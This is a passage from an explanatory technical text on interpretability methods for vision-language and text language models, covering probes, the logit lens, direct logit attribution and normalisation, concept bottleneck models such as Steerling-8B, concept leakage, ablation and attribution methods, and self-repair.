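The size of the gap is also hard to interpret. A probe at chance would have an accuracy of 0.5, so the gap would be 0.5 even if the encoder did not encode the blur and the model never changed its answer. The 83 samples were selected because Qwen3-VL's output barely changed on them, so its rate of 2% is unsurprising. The rates of 6% to 11% for the other five models are better evidence, though when one model's output barely changes on a sample, other models' outputs tend to barely change too.

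An unchanged answer can also be correct. If a picture contains no spoon, blurring part of it should not change the answer to "Is there a spoon?". On POPE, a benchmark of such questions, Qwen3-VL was wrong on 10.5% of the fifth of samples with the lowest sensitivity and on none of the fifth with the highest. On MMVP, which tests basic visual distinctions, it was wrong on 15% of the lowest fifth and 25% of the highest.

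In *Diagnosing Visual Ignorance in Vision-Language Models*, Zhou, Zhang and Wang (2026) looked for information about the answer itself, which makes their evidence more relevant here. Across three models and twelve benchmarks, they could read the evidence for the correct answer from intermediate layers, but it had little effect on the output until the final layers. When they swapped activations between runs, the answer shifted only if they included the late activations.

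### What a successful probe leaves open

A trained probe may succeed because it has learned the task from its labels, or because it reads information in a form that the rest of the model cannot use. A retrained last layer may succeed for the same reasons.

Control tasks help with the first problem. The experimenter keeps the activations and the type of probe but replaces the labels with arbitrary ones. For instance, every car might count as "blue" and every dog as "green", whatever their real colours. We would not expect the model to represent these labels, so a probe can get them right only by learning which label goes with which object. If a probe scores 95% on the real colours and 90% on the arbitrary ones, its success is only weak evidence that the model encodes colour. A score of 30% on the arbitrary labels would make the 95% stronger evidence.

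Keeping the probe simple is another safeguard, as it was for the retrained last layer. VELens receives only one number per layer. Veikherman and colleagues also tested it on attribute values they had left out of its training, such as a new colour, and it outperformed the other probes they tried. A probe that had only memorised the training colours should have failed this test.

However, a negative result is harder to interpret when the probe is simple. *Where Do Vision Language Models Fail at 3D Reasoning?* (2026) warns that pooling, which combines the vectors of many patches into one, limits what a failed probe can establish. It cites a study in which a quadratic probe on separate patch vectors recovered whether two patches belong to the same object. A linear probe on the average of those vectors could easily miss such a relation.

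VELens can only find evidence for which the vocabulary has a word. This limitation may matter a great deal, because *VLMs Need Words* (2026) reports that models match shapes, faces and parts of objects much better when they can name what they are comparing. The paper argues that models fail to use visual detail because they lack names for it. Training on the specific task also helped, which suggests that the models could learn to use such detail.

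Neither safeguard shows that a model uses the information a probe finds. The most direct test is to change that information and see whether the model's answer changes to match. An experimenter could replace the pattern for "red" in the visual tokens with the pattern for "green", leave everything else unchanged, and ask for the colour again.

Zhang, who ran the blur experiments, later tried a version of this test in *Encoded but Disconnected* (2026), applying the logit lens to the last position of the prompt in three models. In 68.5% to 91.0% of the models' errors on POPE, the right answer ranked first in at least one middle layer. Zhang then replaced whole activations at these layers with activations from other examples. This corrected the answer in none of 50 pairs for LLaVA-1.5, none of 44 for Qwen2.5-VL, and at most 1 of 50 for InternVL3. Zhang concluded that the answer encoded in the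 middle layers does not drive the output.

The design of the experiment weakens this conclusion. Zhang used only pairs of examples with opposite right answers. If the model wrongly answers "no", the right answer is "yes", so the right answer to the other example is "no". Pasting in an activation that favours "no" should not produce "yes", even in a model that relies entirely on that activation.

It is also doubtful that the middle layers encoded anything about the picture. In LLaVA, they ranked the right answer first in at least 95% of the errors where the model answered "no", but in fewer than 5% of those where it answered "yes". Layers that favoured "yes" for every image would produce the same pattern. Adding their scores to the final scores corrected 122 of 142 errors in one group where the model had answered "no", but none of 51 where it had answered "yes". Zhang notes that applying one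 such intervention to the whole benchmark does not raise overall accuracy, which is also consistent with a general push towards "yes".

Interventions on attention provide better evidence. Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Seeing but Not Believing*, used masking to highlight the image regions that a model's deep layers had picked out as evidence. This improved accuracy in four model families without further training. This result and the attention experiment by Veikherman and colleagues show that some wrong answers can be corrected without replacing the encoder.

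### Cases in which the encoder is at fault

The evidence that encoders cause failures mostly concerns spatial relations. *How Do VLMs Fail?* (2026) reports that failures on single-step spatial questions were concentrated where the model encodes object positions.

Changing the encoder tests this more directly. *Where Do Vision Language Models Fail at 3D Reasoning?* reports that earlier studies traced spatial failures partly to the training objective of CLIP, a widely used type of encoder that learns to match images with captions. Captions often don't mention whether a cup is to the left of a plate, so this objective does little to train the encoder to record it. The studies also traced the failures to the conversion of a two-dimensional image into a one-dimensional sequence of tokens. Versions of LLaVA with other encoder objectives and two-dimensional position codes reasoned better about space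 but still made errors. Language models given text descriptions with coordinates instead of images also made spatial errors, so the encoder is probably not the only cause.

Encoders don't always lose positions, either. *Diagnosing Bottlenecks in Data Visualization Understanding by Vision-Language Models* (2025) reports that linear probes recovered the coordinates of points in charts with 100% accuracy from the encoders of three models. Probes on the language models' layers were less accurate, which led the researchers to suspect a problem in the hand-off from encoder to language model. Isolated points on a chart may be easier to encode than the arrangement of objects in a photograph.

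The relative frequency of the two kinds of failure therefore depends on what the question is about. The estimates of 84.4% and 70.0% apply to colours, materials and shapes. Veikherman and colleagues say their method would need substantial extensions to handle spatial relations or counting.

### Errors from missing knowledge

Some questions about images require facts that the image does not contain. *Failing to See or Failing to Know?* (Vo, Vazhentsev and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which a model places the Mukden Palace in Beijing, when it is in Shenyang. The model might have mistaken the building for another palace, or it might have recognised the building without knowing where it is.

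Vo and colleagues separated such cases in four models, using 6,979 questions about species and about famous people, landmarks, logos and paintings. They had first removed every question that any of the models could answer with a blank image. They then applied three checks:

1. Ask whether the image shows the correct entity, and repeat the question with three random wrong entities of the same kind. Unless the model gets all four right, count the entity as unknown.
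2. If the model recognises the entity, ask the original question.
3. If the answer is wrong, ask again with the entity's name in the question. If the model now succeeds, it knew the fact but could not recall it from the image. If it fails again, count the fact as unknown.

The table gives the share of all questions with each outcome, as a range over the four models.

| Outcome | Species | People, landmarks, logos and paintings |
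|---|---|---|
| Unknown entity | 6.4–26.4% | 9.2–22.7% |
| Known fact, not recalled from the image | 13.0–21.3% | 14.4–21.0% |
| Unknown fact | 50.7–63.8% | 36.8–37.7% |

Unknown facts were usually the most common reason for failure. They fit neither of Veikherman and colleagues' two categories, because neither a better encoder nor better use of the visual evidence would supply the missing fact. Vo and colleagues caution that their labels describe test results and do not establish causes. For instance, a model might distinguish a moth from three random insects without representing it precisely enough to answer a question about its species.

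When a model knows a fact but can't recall it from an image, the failure is closer to one of utilisation. In *Too Late to Recall*, Venhoff, Khakzar and colleagues describe the task as a two-hop problem, in which the model must first represent the entity from the image and then recall facts about it. As Vo and colleagues summarise this work, recognition happens too late in the language model, which blocks the recall of even well-known facts. The model performs better if it has to name the entity before answering, because the name is then part of the text and passes through every layer from the start.

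## Whether a text-only language model divides into features and prediction

A text-only language model has no image encoder, so the only obvious place to separate features from prediction in its diagram is just before the unembedding, which turns the last vector of the residual stream into a score for each token. *Principles and Practice of Deep Representation Learning* (2026) presents GPT-2 as a large backbone followed by a linear "task-specific head". *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) adds that developers can replace the head and use the same backbone for a different task. On this view, everything before the unembedding is the feature extractor.

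### What the last layer contributes

The unembedding holds one vector w_v for each token v. If h is the final vector of the stream, the score of v is w_v · h (multiply the two vectors entry by entry and add up the results), and its probability is

p(v) ∝ exp(w_v · h)

If "Rome" scores 1 higher than "Paris", it is therefore about 2.7 times as probable.

Wang (2026), in *Learning Representations through Token Prediction*, works out what accurate prediction requires of w_v and h. Tokens that occur in similar contexts, as "Tuesday" and "Wednesday" might, get nearby vectors w_v, although the guarantee is weak for rare tokens. In a simulation with 16 groups of related tokens, the distance between two groups' vectors correlated at 0.79 with the difference between their contexts. The vector h then picks out one probability distribution from all those that the head can express.

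This means h is already the prediction in compressed form, and the head only expands it. Calling everything before the head a feature extractor is formally correct but not very informative, because that part almost entirely determines the answer. Still, h also serves as a set of features in the usual sense, and Wang derives conditions under which a linear probe on h can classify text for other purposes. Wang doesn't identify where features end and prediction begins inside the backbone, since this part of the theory treats the backbone as an arbitrary function.

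The head can also cause errors. A vocabulary usually has far more tokens than h has entries, so the head cannot produce some distributions, whatever the value of h. *Copy-Paste Language Models* (2026) describes this limit, known as the softmax bottleneck. In an extreme case, h is a single number, and the token vectors are 1 for "Rome", 0 for "Paris" and −1 for "Milan". A positive h makes "Rome" the most probable token and a negative h makes "Milan" the most probable, but no h makes "Paris" more probable than both. In real models, h has thousands of entries, so the constraint is much milder.

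### Splitting a score into contributions

To look inside the backbone, researchers often start with direct logit attribution ("logit" is another word for a token's score). Because the final stream is a sum, the score of a token with unembedding vector w is one too, if we ignore normalisation for now:

w · h = w · h_0 + w · Attn_1 + w · MLP_1 + … + w · Attn_L + w · MLP_L

Each attention term divides further into one term per head. Suppose head A contributes 3 to the score of "Rome", a later feed-forward block B contributes 2, head C, after B, contributes −1, and everything else contributes 0. The score is then 3 + 2 − 1 = 4.

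Adding the same amount to every token's score doesn't change the probabilities, so it often makes more sense to divide the difference between two tokens' scores among the parts. If A also contributes 3 to "Paris", while B and C contribute nothing to it, then "Rome" leads by 4 − 3 = 1. A accounts for none of this lead, B for 2 and C for −1. Head A might be promoting European capitals in general.

One can also split a head's contribution by the position it reads from. *Steering Instruction Hierarchies at Inference Time* (2026) does this to compare how much two parts of a prompt contribute to the next token.

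### Normalisation

Most transformers rescale the final vector before the unembedding, typically by dividing it by a measure of its size, ρ. *A Circuit for In-Context Learning* (2026) shows that the split stays exact for a single prompt, because every term is divided by the same ρ. If ρ = 2, the contributions of 3, 2 and −1 become 1.5, 1 and −0.5, which add up to a score of 2.

But ρ depends on all the components, so we can't use these numbers to predict the score if one were missing. Without A, the sum falls to 2 − 1 = 1. If ρ also falls, from 2 to 1, the new score is 1. Removing A therefore lowers the score by 1, although its listed contribution was 1.5. The usual workaround is to treat ρ as a constant, which *Dictionary Learning Improves Patch-Free Circuit Discovery in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2024) describes as a widely used trick. This simplifies the arithmetic by ignoring how normalisation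 changes when a component is missing.

Direct logit attribution can even credit a component that has no effect on the score. If a block adds half of the existing stream back into the stream, the sum rises from 4 to 6 and ρ rises from 2 to 3, so the score is still 2, but the method assigns a third of it to the block. *READ* (2026) identifies the same problem in video models and corrects for it by using only changes in the stream's direction.

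*Transformers Don't Need LayerNorm at Inference Time* (2025) measures the size of the error by comparing each attention head's attributed contribution with the actual change in the output when that contribution is subtracted from the final stream. On average, the two differed by about 49% of the true effect. In a model without normalisation, they matched exactly.

This attribution method may be better at finding the important components than at measuring their contributions. *How does GPT-2 compute greater-than?* (2023) checked its attributions for individual neurons against a patching method that handles normalisation properly, and the results differed only in magnitude. The comparison covered one small model on one task.

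### Effects through later layers

Direct contributions would leave out indirect effects even if the correction for normalisation were perfect. Suppose B contributes its 2 only because A has written "Italian landmark" to the stream. Removing A then removes both contributions and leaves −1, so A's total effect is 5, although its direct contribution is 3 (again ignoring normalisation). An earlier head that detects the Colosseum might have a direct contribution of zero, even if the answer depends on it completely.

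*Does Circuit Analysis Interpretability Scale?* (2023) studied how Chinchilla, a large language model, answers multiple-choice questions. The direct effects of 45 attention heads and feed-forward blocks accounted for almost all of the model's performance, but the direct and total effects of individual components often differed. In one case, most of the total effect passed through other heads that pick out the correct letter. The paper suggests that the last layers may also weaken scores that are too strong, which would make a component's total effect smaller than its direct one.

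*A Circuit for In-Context Learning* contains a similar warning about a model that learns a classification from examples in its prompt. Swapping the classes changed the score difference between two labels by −1.33. Layers 30 to 35 accounted for −1.12 of this, and a group of heads called "readers" directly accounted for only −0.36. But some of what the later layers wrote came from the readers, so the direct figure understates the readers' role. *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (2026) separates direct from indirect effects by blocking the indirect paths when it calculates how one part influences another, whether the parts are in neighbouring or distant layers.

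Direct logit attribution therefore identifies the parts that wrote the answer into the residual stream, but the model may have computed the answer much earlier.

### Reading predictions from intermediate layers

The logit lens is one way to look for that earlier work. It applies the unembedding to an intermediate layer, as VELens did. If we ignore normalisation, the result is a running total of the direct contributions. In the example, the score of "Rome" is 3 after A, 5 after B and 4 after C. *Summing Up the Facts* (2024) therefore describes direct logit attribution as an extension of the logit lens to single components.

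The layer where the right answer first reaches the top of the logit lens's ranking may not be where prediction begins. A middle layer may represent "Rome" in a direction that the unembedding does not read, and the logit lens would not show it until a later layer converted it to one that the unembedding does read.

Trained variants, such as the tuned lens, address this by fitting a separate linear map for each layer to reproduce the model's final prediction from that layer's activations. Such a map can detect the answer before the conversion. However, it can also produce an answer that the layer doesn't yet represent, just as a retrained last layer can learn part of the task itself. If layer 10 represents only "Colosseum", the map may have learned to associate "Colosseum" with "Rome" and output "Rome" before the model has retrieved the city. The two kinds of lens can therefore place the start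 of the same prediction at different layers, and neither shows that later layers use the information it detects.

Looking for a single starting point is also a problem because a transformer predicts the next token at every position while preparing information that later positions will need. At "Colosseum", a middle layer could have finished predicting "is" while still extracting features of the building for the later prediction of "Rome". The lens at that position shows only the prediction of "is". Depth matters to some extent, since many neurons in the earliest layers are tied to a particular language, but this doesn't mark a boundary between features and prediction.

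### A synthetic task with two known stages

Researchers have found a fairly clear boundary in transformers trained on artificial data. The task involves in-context learning, in which a model infers a rule from examples in its prompt without any change to its parameters. Garg, Tsipras and Liang (2022), in *What Can Transformers Learn In-Context?*, had trained transformers from scratch to infer linear rules about as well as the best standard method, least squares. Guo, Hu and colleagues (2023), in *How Do Transformers Learn In-Context Beyond Simple Functions?*, added a step that the model had to perform first. Each label in their prompts follows

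y_i = w · Φ(x_i) + noise

The function Φ is the same in every prompt, but w varies. As a simplified example, let Φ(x) = x² and leave out the noise. One prompt might give the pairs (1, 3) and (2, 12), so w = 3 and the answer for x = 3 is 27. Another might give (1, −1) and (2, −4), so w = −1 and the answer for x = 3 is −9. A model can store the squaring in its parameters, but it has to work out w from the pairs in each prompt.

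In the experiments, each x was a list of 20 numbers and Φ was a small neural network with random, fixed weights. Guo and colleagues proved that a transformer could solve the task by computing Φ(x_i) in its lower layers and fitting w in its upper ones. They then trained 12-layer transformers, which came close to the lowest achievable error, and tested whether these worked the same way.

They first used linear probes. The error in reading Φ(x_i) from the activations fell through the lower layers and then rose again, while the error in reading the best prediction of y_i kept falling through the final layer. The representation also appeared later at the label positions than at the input positions, as expected if the model copied it across before fitting w. The stages were especially distinct in one model, which computed Φ by layer 5, copied it at layer 6 and began fitting w at layer 7. They were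 less distinct in other models.

Probes cannot establish that the upper layers do the fitting, so Guo and colleagues also ran a transplant test. They cut a trained model at layer 4, discarded the layers below the cut, and gave the upper layers new problems in which y was a linear function of x itself. The upper layers had been trained on input in the format that the lower layers produced, so the researchers trained a small adapter to convert the new problems into that format. The best version of the adapter was a single transformer layer.

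With this adapter, the upper layers solved the new problems almost as well as possible. A single transformer layer trained alone did no better than a trivial guess, so the upper layers, rather than the adapter, must have done most of the fitting. This kind of test is rarely possible in image classifiers, because a new extractor doesn't usually fit the old head.

Guo and colleagues acknowledge that their data are synthetic and their representation functions idealised. The task suits this experiment unusually well, because the researchers know Φ and can check for it directly, and because every prompt requires the same two steps in the same order.

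Ordinary text has no agreed Φ, and the same piece of information can be a feature in one prompt and the prediction in another. After "The Colosseum is in", the model predicts "Rome". After "The mayor of the city where the Colosseum stands is", it may need to work out "Rome" before it can predict a name. A layer that retrieves "Rome" would be doing prediction in the first prompt and feature extraction in the second. Some prompts also need many steps and others hardly any, so there is little reason to expect a single division between features and prediction to work for all of them.

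### Language models with a concept bottleneck

If training doesn't produce a boundary, developers can build one in. In 2020, Koh and colleagues introduced the concept bottleneck model, which *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (Madsen, Ismail and colleagues, 2026) summarises as a two-stage network. The first stage maps the input to a list of named concepts, such as "blue wings" and "hooked beak" for a bird photograph, and is trained on examples that people have labelled with those concepts. The second stage predicts the answer from the list alone. If the second stage is linear, each concept makes a separate contribution to the score, and a user can correct a concept and see how the answer changes.

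*Concept Bottleneck Large Language Models* (Sun, Oikarinen and colleagues, 2024) applied this idea to language models. Its text classifiers used between 208 and 476 concepts per dataset, such as "overpriced" for restaurant reviews. Their accuracy was close to that of an ordinary fine-tuned model on all four datasets, and on one it was 98.1%, against 97.8% for the ordinary model.

Generating text is harder, because no practical list of concepts contains everything needed to choose the next word. Sun and colleagues therefore added a layer of unlabelled units alongside the concept units. The final layer could then use only the unlabelled units and bypass the concept units. To discourage this, the researchers trained a small classifier to recognise the concepts from the unlabelled units, while training those units to make the classifier fail.

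They tested the result by setting one concept unit to a high value and the others to zero, then checking whether the generated text matched the chosen concept.

| Dataset | Concept detected correctly, without → with the extra training | Generated text matched the chosen concept, without → with the extra training |
|---|---|---|
| SST2 (film reviews) | 96.8% → 96.4% | 57% → 82% |
| Yelp (business reviews) | 98.3% → 98.6% | 69% → 95% |
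| AG News (news topics) | 94.2% → 94.4% | 52% → 85% |
| DBpedia (encyclopedia categories) | 99.3% → 99.2% | 21% → 76% |

Without the extra training, the units built to encode the concepts recognised them almost perfectly but had much less influence on the text. These models also had very few concepts, at most 14 on any dataset.

### Steerling-8B

Steerling-8B, which the company Guide Labs released in February 2026, uses a far larger library of more than 33,000 concepts. It is a diffusion language model, which means that it learns to fill in masked tokens instead of always predicting the next one. An automated system labelled passages of its training data with concepts. Between the transformer and the final linear layer, a concept module divides the vector h into three parts:

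h = k + u + ε

Here k is a weighted sum of vectors for the named concepts, u is a weighted sum of vectors for a much larger set of concepts that the model learns without labels, and ε is the remainder. The score of a token with vector w is w · k + w · u + w · ε. This is direct logit attribution with concepts in place of heads and layers. Only a linear map follows the module, so no normalisation or later layers complicate the split.

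The three parts in the equation always add up to the original h, because ε is defined as the remainder, so the final layer receives everything it would have received without the module. Guide Labs' *Steering Interpretable Language Models* describes the module as a bottleneck that forces every prediction through human-interpretable concepts, but the equation does not impose this. Training pushes predictions through the concepts by randomly dropping ε and rewarding u for capturing what the named concepts miss.

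Madsen and colleagues measure success by the share of a prediction's total contributions, ignoring signs, that comes from the named concepts (k) and the discovered ones (u) together. If the named concepts contribute 1, the discovered ones 8 and the remainder 1, the measure is 90%, although the named concepts account for only 10%. A high value shows that the remainder matters little, but it doesn't show that people can understand the prediction.

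Building in the module seems to reduce performance only slightly. In matched training runs with and without it, Madsen and colleagues found a small gap in prediction loss that did not grow as they increased computing power a thousandfold. Guide Labs' *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026), a summary of the report, gives Steerling-8B an average score of 51.6 on seven benchmarks. Six open models that used 2 to 16 times as much computing power averaged between 48.2 and 67.3. All these results come from the company itself. The benchmark comparison is weaker evidence about the module's effect than the matched runs, because the models also differ in their training data.

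The module does not divide the transformer beneath it into parts. It can show that the concept "Mediterranean cuisine" raised the score of "olive", but not which layers detected the concept or how. Madsen and colleagues say that their guarantees do not extend to every neuron or attention head.

### Leakage

Concept attributions also assume that each unit carries only the concept in its label. Researchers call it leakage when a unit carries other information that the predictor can use. Madsen and colleagues give the example of a "sports" unit that also encodes gender. The attribution would correctly measure how much the unit affected the output, but the label would give the wrong explanation.

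A unit can do this through small differences in its value. Suppose "blue wings" takes the value 0.91 for one species and 0.89 for another. A person would read both as "yes", but a predictor that subtracts 0.90 and multiplies by 100 gets +1 for the first species and −1 for the second, so it can tell them apart using a concept they share. *Measuring Leakage in Concept-Based Methods* (2025) explains that leakage arises when the concepts alone don't contain everything relevant to the answer, because encoding the missing information in the concept values then reduces training error. Restricting those values to 0 or 1 reduces leakage but does not eliminate it.

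The classification models of Sun and colleagues show how leakage could enter through the labels. Their method assigns each concept to a class, then sets the concept's training target to zero for every text from another class. If "overpriced" belongs to the negative class, its target is zero for a positive review, even one that complains about the prices. The unit for "overpriced" therefore learns partly whether the review is negative. Setting these targets to zero raised accuracy on Yelp from 93.1% to 98.1%.

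When Sun and colleagues switched off the "overpriced" unit, the classification of 2,726 Yelp reviews changed from negative to positive. A separate language model judged that 79% of these reviews clearly implied that something was overpriced, which Sun and colleagues take as a sign that the unit works as intended. The second model may have misjudged the other 21%, or the unit may also carry some general negativity.

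The most direct remedy is to train the predictor on the true concept labels instead of the first stage's values, so the predictor never learns what the small differences in those values mean. *Concept Bottleneck Language Models For protein design* (2024) takes this approach and states that it makes leakage impossible. The drawback is that the predictor is not trained on the imperfect concept values it will receive in use.

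Steerling-8B compromises by always giving its final layer the true labels for the named concepts early in training, and giving them only some of the time later. On steps without the true labels, training can still push extra information into the named concepts. Another part of the training discourages overlap between the named and discovered concepts, but it adjusts only the discovered ones, so it cannot remove extra information from a named concept.

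Cagliyan, Ozdemir and colleagues (2026) replace the concept units with ordinary language in *Caption Bottleneck Models*. One model writes a caption for an image, and a classifier sees only the caption. They call the design leakage-free by construction, because visual information can reach the classifier only through the text. The choice of words could still carry more than their plain meaning, for instance if the captioning model tends to use "perched" for one species and "sitting" for another. But a person can read everything the classifier receives, whereas a concept unit's value of 0.91 doesn't show what information it carries.

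## What removing a component shows, and how other components compensate

To find out what a model would do without a component, researchers ablate it and run the rest of the model as usual. The result depends on what they put in the component's place and on how later components respond.

### Zero, mean and resample ablation

Suppose a model judges whether statements are true. One of its neurons has an activation of 11 on true statements and 9 on false ones. Later components treat values above 10 as evidence of truth and values below 10 as evidence of falsehood. An experimenter could ablate this neuron in three common ways:

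- Zero ablation sets the activation to 0. This tests what the model does when the neuron adds nothing to the residual stream.
- Mean ablation sets the activation to its average over many inputs, here 10. This tests what the model does when the neuron's output no longer depends on the input.
- Resample ablation sets the activation to its value on some other input. This tests what the model does when the neuron responds to the wrong input.

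For a true statement, a randomly drawn replacement is 11 about half the time, and nothing changes. Otherwise it is 9, and the neuron supplies evidence for the wrong answer. Resampling can therefore give the rest of the model false information as well as remove information. It is also noisy, as McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) found in *The Hydra Effect* when they drew replacements from 15 other prompts and the effect varied substantially between replacements.

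Zero ablation causes a different problem here, because 0 is far below the neuron's normal range. For every statement, the later components now receive a much stronger signal of falsehood than the neuron normally produces. The model will probably get true statements wrong by a wide margin, and its correct answers to false statements may become more confident. An experimenter who tested only false statements could conclude that the neuron had been making the model perform worse.

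The damage can also be unrelated to the neuron's function. Suppose a second neuron detects questions, and its input includes the first neuron's output, which is always close to 10. Training has set the second neuron's threshold to account for this. Zeroing the first neuron lowers the second neuron's input by about 10, so the second neuron never reaches its threshold and the model stops recognising questions, even though the first neuron carried no information about them.

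Shah, Ilyas and Mądry (2024) point out in *Decomposing and Editing Predictions by Modeling Model Computation* that ablating a component does not really remove it. The rest of the network still receives a value from it, and that value may lie outside the range the network learned to handle. Mean ablation reduces this risk but does not eliminate it. In the example, the neuron never takes its mean value of 10, and the average of many activation vectors may be a vector that no input produces. Resampling uses values that do occur, but it may put them in combinations with other activations that don't, as when one head carries information about the Louvre while the others process the Colosseum.

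### Attribution scores as predictions of ablation effects

Ablating components one at a time gives a list of separate effects. Shah and colleagues wanted scores that would also predict what happens when several components are missing together. For one input, they define a component attribution as a set of weights w_i and a constant b such that

output after ablation ≈ b + the sum of w_i over the components that remain

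If b = 1 and three heads have weights of 3, 2 and −1, the predicted output of the intact model is 5. Ablating the first and third heads should leave 1 + 2 = 3. Unlike direct logit attribution, which divides up the score from a single run, these weights give predictions that we can test with further ablations.

Their method, COAR, ablates a random 5% or 10% of the components, records the output, and repeats this 50,000 to 200,000 times with different random sets. It then uses regression to find the weights that best predict the recorded outputs. Shah and colleagues tested COAR mostly on image classifiers, but also applied it to two language models, GPT-2 and Phi-2.

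For a ResNet-50 with 22,720 components, the predictions had an average correlation of 0.65 with the results of new random ablations of 5% of the components. Scores from ablating one component at a time reached only 0.34, which suggests that a component's effect often depends on which other components are ablated. A correlation of 0.65 leaves more than half of the variation in the outputs unexplained.

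More recent methods often aim for a ranking instead of a prediction. Arora, Acharya and colleagues (2026), in *Matryoshka Attribution*, learn one score per component, such that keeping the top k components preserves the behaviour as well as possible for every k. Training works as follows:

1. Pick a random number k of components to keep.
2. Give component i a mask value σ(s_i + c), where s_i is its current score and σ squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. Choose c so that the mask values add up to k.
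3. Run the model with each component's activation mixed from two sources. The mask value is the share that comes from the current run, and the rest comes from a run on a contrasting input.
4. Adjust the scores by gradient descent so that the model keeps its original answer.

For components with scores of 2, 0 and −2, the mask values are about 0.71, 0.25 and 0.04 when k = 1, and about 0.96, 0.75 and 0.29 when k = 2. Every component's mask value rises with k, so the set for a smaller k is contained in the set for a larger one.

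The scores only rank the components. Adding 5 to every score would change nothing, because c would fall by 5. A score of 2 therefore doesn't mean that a component adds 2 to the output.

Arora and colleagues report that Matryoshka attribution ranked first on the leaderboard of the Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark, which covers 12 combinations of tasks and models, up to Llama-3.1-8B. The benchmark keeps the top-ranked parts of a model, resamples the rest, and measures the right answer's lead over its rival as a fraction of that lead in the whole model. The score is the area under the curve of this fraction against the share of parts kept. For circuits made of connections between components, Matryoshka attribution averaged 5.6 and the runner-up averaged 1.95.

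If every subset in a ranking exactly matched the whole model, the ranking would score only about 1. A score of 5.6 means that some subsets favour the right answer far more strongly than the whole model does, presumably because they leave out components that work against that answer. Arora and colleagues acknowledge that values far above 1 can hide poor results at other circuit sizes, and that large circuits dominate the score. They therefore propose a second measure, which counts how often the right answer stays ahead and gives small circuits more weight. On that measure, their method was either the best or close behind integrated gradients, an older technique, depending on the type of component.

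### How AND and OR produce the same scores

A single number per component can hide how components work together. For example, a model might output 100 when components A and B are both intact and 0 when both are missing. This could be because each contributes 50 independently, because the output needs both, or because either one is enough. The last two cases are the AND and OR gates that Heimersheim and Nanda use to distinguish necessity from sufficiency.

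| | Independent | A and B both needed | A or B enough |
|---|---|---|---|
| Output with A removed | 50 | 0 | 100 |
| Output with B removed | 50 | 0 | 100 |
| Sum of the two separate effects | 100% | 200% | 0% |
| Shapley value of each component | 50 | 50 | 50 |
| Interaction | 0 | −100 | +100 |

Suppose two components are removed one at a time and the effects are added up. If the output needs both components, each removal eliminates all of it, so the effects add up to 200% and can't be shares of a whole. If either component is enough, neither removal changes the output, so the effects add up to 0% even though the output depends entirely on the pair.

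Shapley values, from game theory, avoid this problem by averaging each component's contribution over every order in which the components could be added to an empty model. In the AND case, the first component adds 0 and the second adds 100. Each component comes first in one of the two orders, so each averages 50. In the OR case, the first adds 100 and the second adds 0, and each again averages 50. The values correctly add up to 100, but they are the same for three mechanisms that respond very differently to damage.

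The interaction distinguishes the three cases. It is the effect of removing both components minus the sum of the effects of removing each one alone, which gives 100 − 200 = −100 for AND and 100 − 0 = +100 for OR. Calculating it requires removing the two together.

A regression like COAR's has a related problem, because its weights depend on how many components it ablates at once. If each component is missing with probability p, removing A in the OR case matters only when B is also missing, so A's fitted weight is 100p. In the AND case, removing A matters only when B is present, so the weight is 100(1 − p). With p = 5%, the weights are 5 for OR and 95 for AND. With p = 50%, both are 50, as with Shapley values.

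Scores fitted with one share of components ablated may therefore predict less well when that share changes. In Shah and colleagues' smallest network, the correlation fell from 0.74 to 0.68 when the share rose from the 10% used for fitting to 15%. This loss is modest, but the share changed only slightly.

A complete account would need the model's output with every possible combination of components removed. GPT-2 small, a common test model, has 144 attention heads, which gives more than 10^43 combinations, so researchers have to guess which ones matter.

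### Self-repair

In the OR case, B does the same thing whether or not A is present. In transformers, however, the output of later components can change after an ablation and offset part of the loss. Researchers call this self-repair.

McGrath and colleagues studied this compensation in a 7-billion-parameter model from the Chinchilla family, using factual prompts such as "Honus Wagner professionally plays the sport of". They measured each layer's direct effect on the score of the model's top token, and then the total effect of ablating that layer. For most layers and prompts, the direct effect was larger than the total effect. They had expected the total effect to be at least as large, because ablating a layer removes its direct contribution and may also disrupt later layers that rely on it.

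To find out why, they ablated one attention layer and remeasured the direct effects of all the other layers. In the examples they show, a single later attention layer contributed much more than before, and the other attention layers barely changed. Many late feed-forward blocks, which normally lower the top token's score, lowered it less.

For example, suppose an attention layer contributes 3 to the score. After its removal, a later attention layer's contribution rises from 1 to 2, and a feed-forward block's rises from −1.5 to −0.5. The score falls by only 3 − 1 − 1 = 1. An experimenter using this fall alone would estimate the layer's contribution at a third of its actual size.

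McGrath and colleagues named this the Hydra effect, after the monster that grows new heads when one is cut off. They point out that the name is an exaggeration, because the score still falls on average. They did not expect the effect in this model, since it was trained without randomly switching off parts of the network, a technique that encourages redundancy. *Hierarchical Latent Structures in Data Generation Process Unify Mechanistic Phenomena across Scale* (2026) reports the effect in toy models too.

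Several mechanisms could contribute to this compensation. *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, by Rushing and Nanda (2024), attributes part of the effect to normalisation, which can enlarge the remaining contributions when one is missing, and part to a few late neurons that oppose an earlier attention head less when that head is removed. Similarly, McDougall and colleagues found a head in GPT-2 small that suppresses whatever token the model is about to predict. When an earlier component that promotes this token is ablated, the head suppresses the token less.

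In *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026) dispute a conclusion they attribute to Rushing and Nanda, that self-repair is noisy and unlikely to have a single explanation.

### Finding backups by removing the primary components first

Self-repair makes backup components hard to find, because ablating a backup in the intact model may have little effect. Gong, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional Co-Ablation*, therefore ablate each candidate twice, once in the intact model and once after removing a chosen set of primary components. Its score is

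effect of ablating it with the primary set removed − effect of ablating it in the intact model

B's score is the effect of removing it when A has already been removed, minus the effect of removing it when A is present. If either A or B is enough to produce the output and A is the primary component, B scores 100 − 0 = 100. If the output needs both, B scores 0 − 100 = −100. An irrelevant component scores 0. Gong and colleagues prove that, in principle, a completely dormant backup and an irrelevant component can look identical under any measurement of single components in the intact model.

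One test of the method used a well-studied task for GPT-2 small. Given "Mary and John went to the store; John gave a drink to", the model should answer "Mary". Earlier research had identified three "name-mover" heads that promote the right name, along with eight backups. Removing the three name movers lowers the right name's lead over the wrong one from 2.57 to 2.29, about 11%, and the eight backups' direct contribution rises from 0.57 to 1.68.

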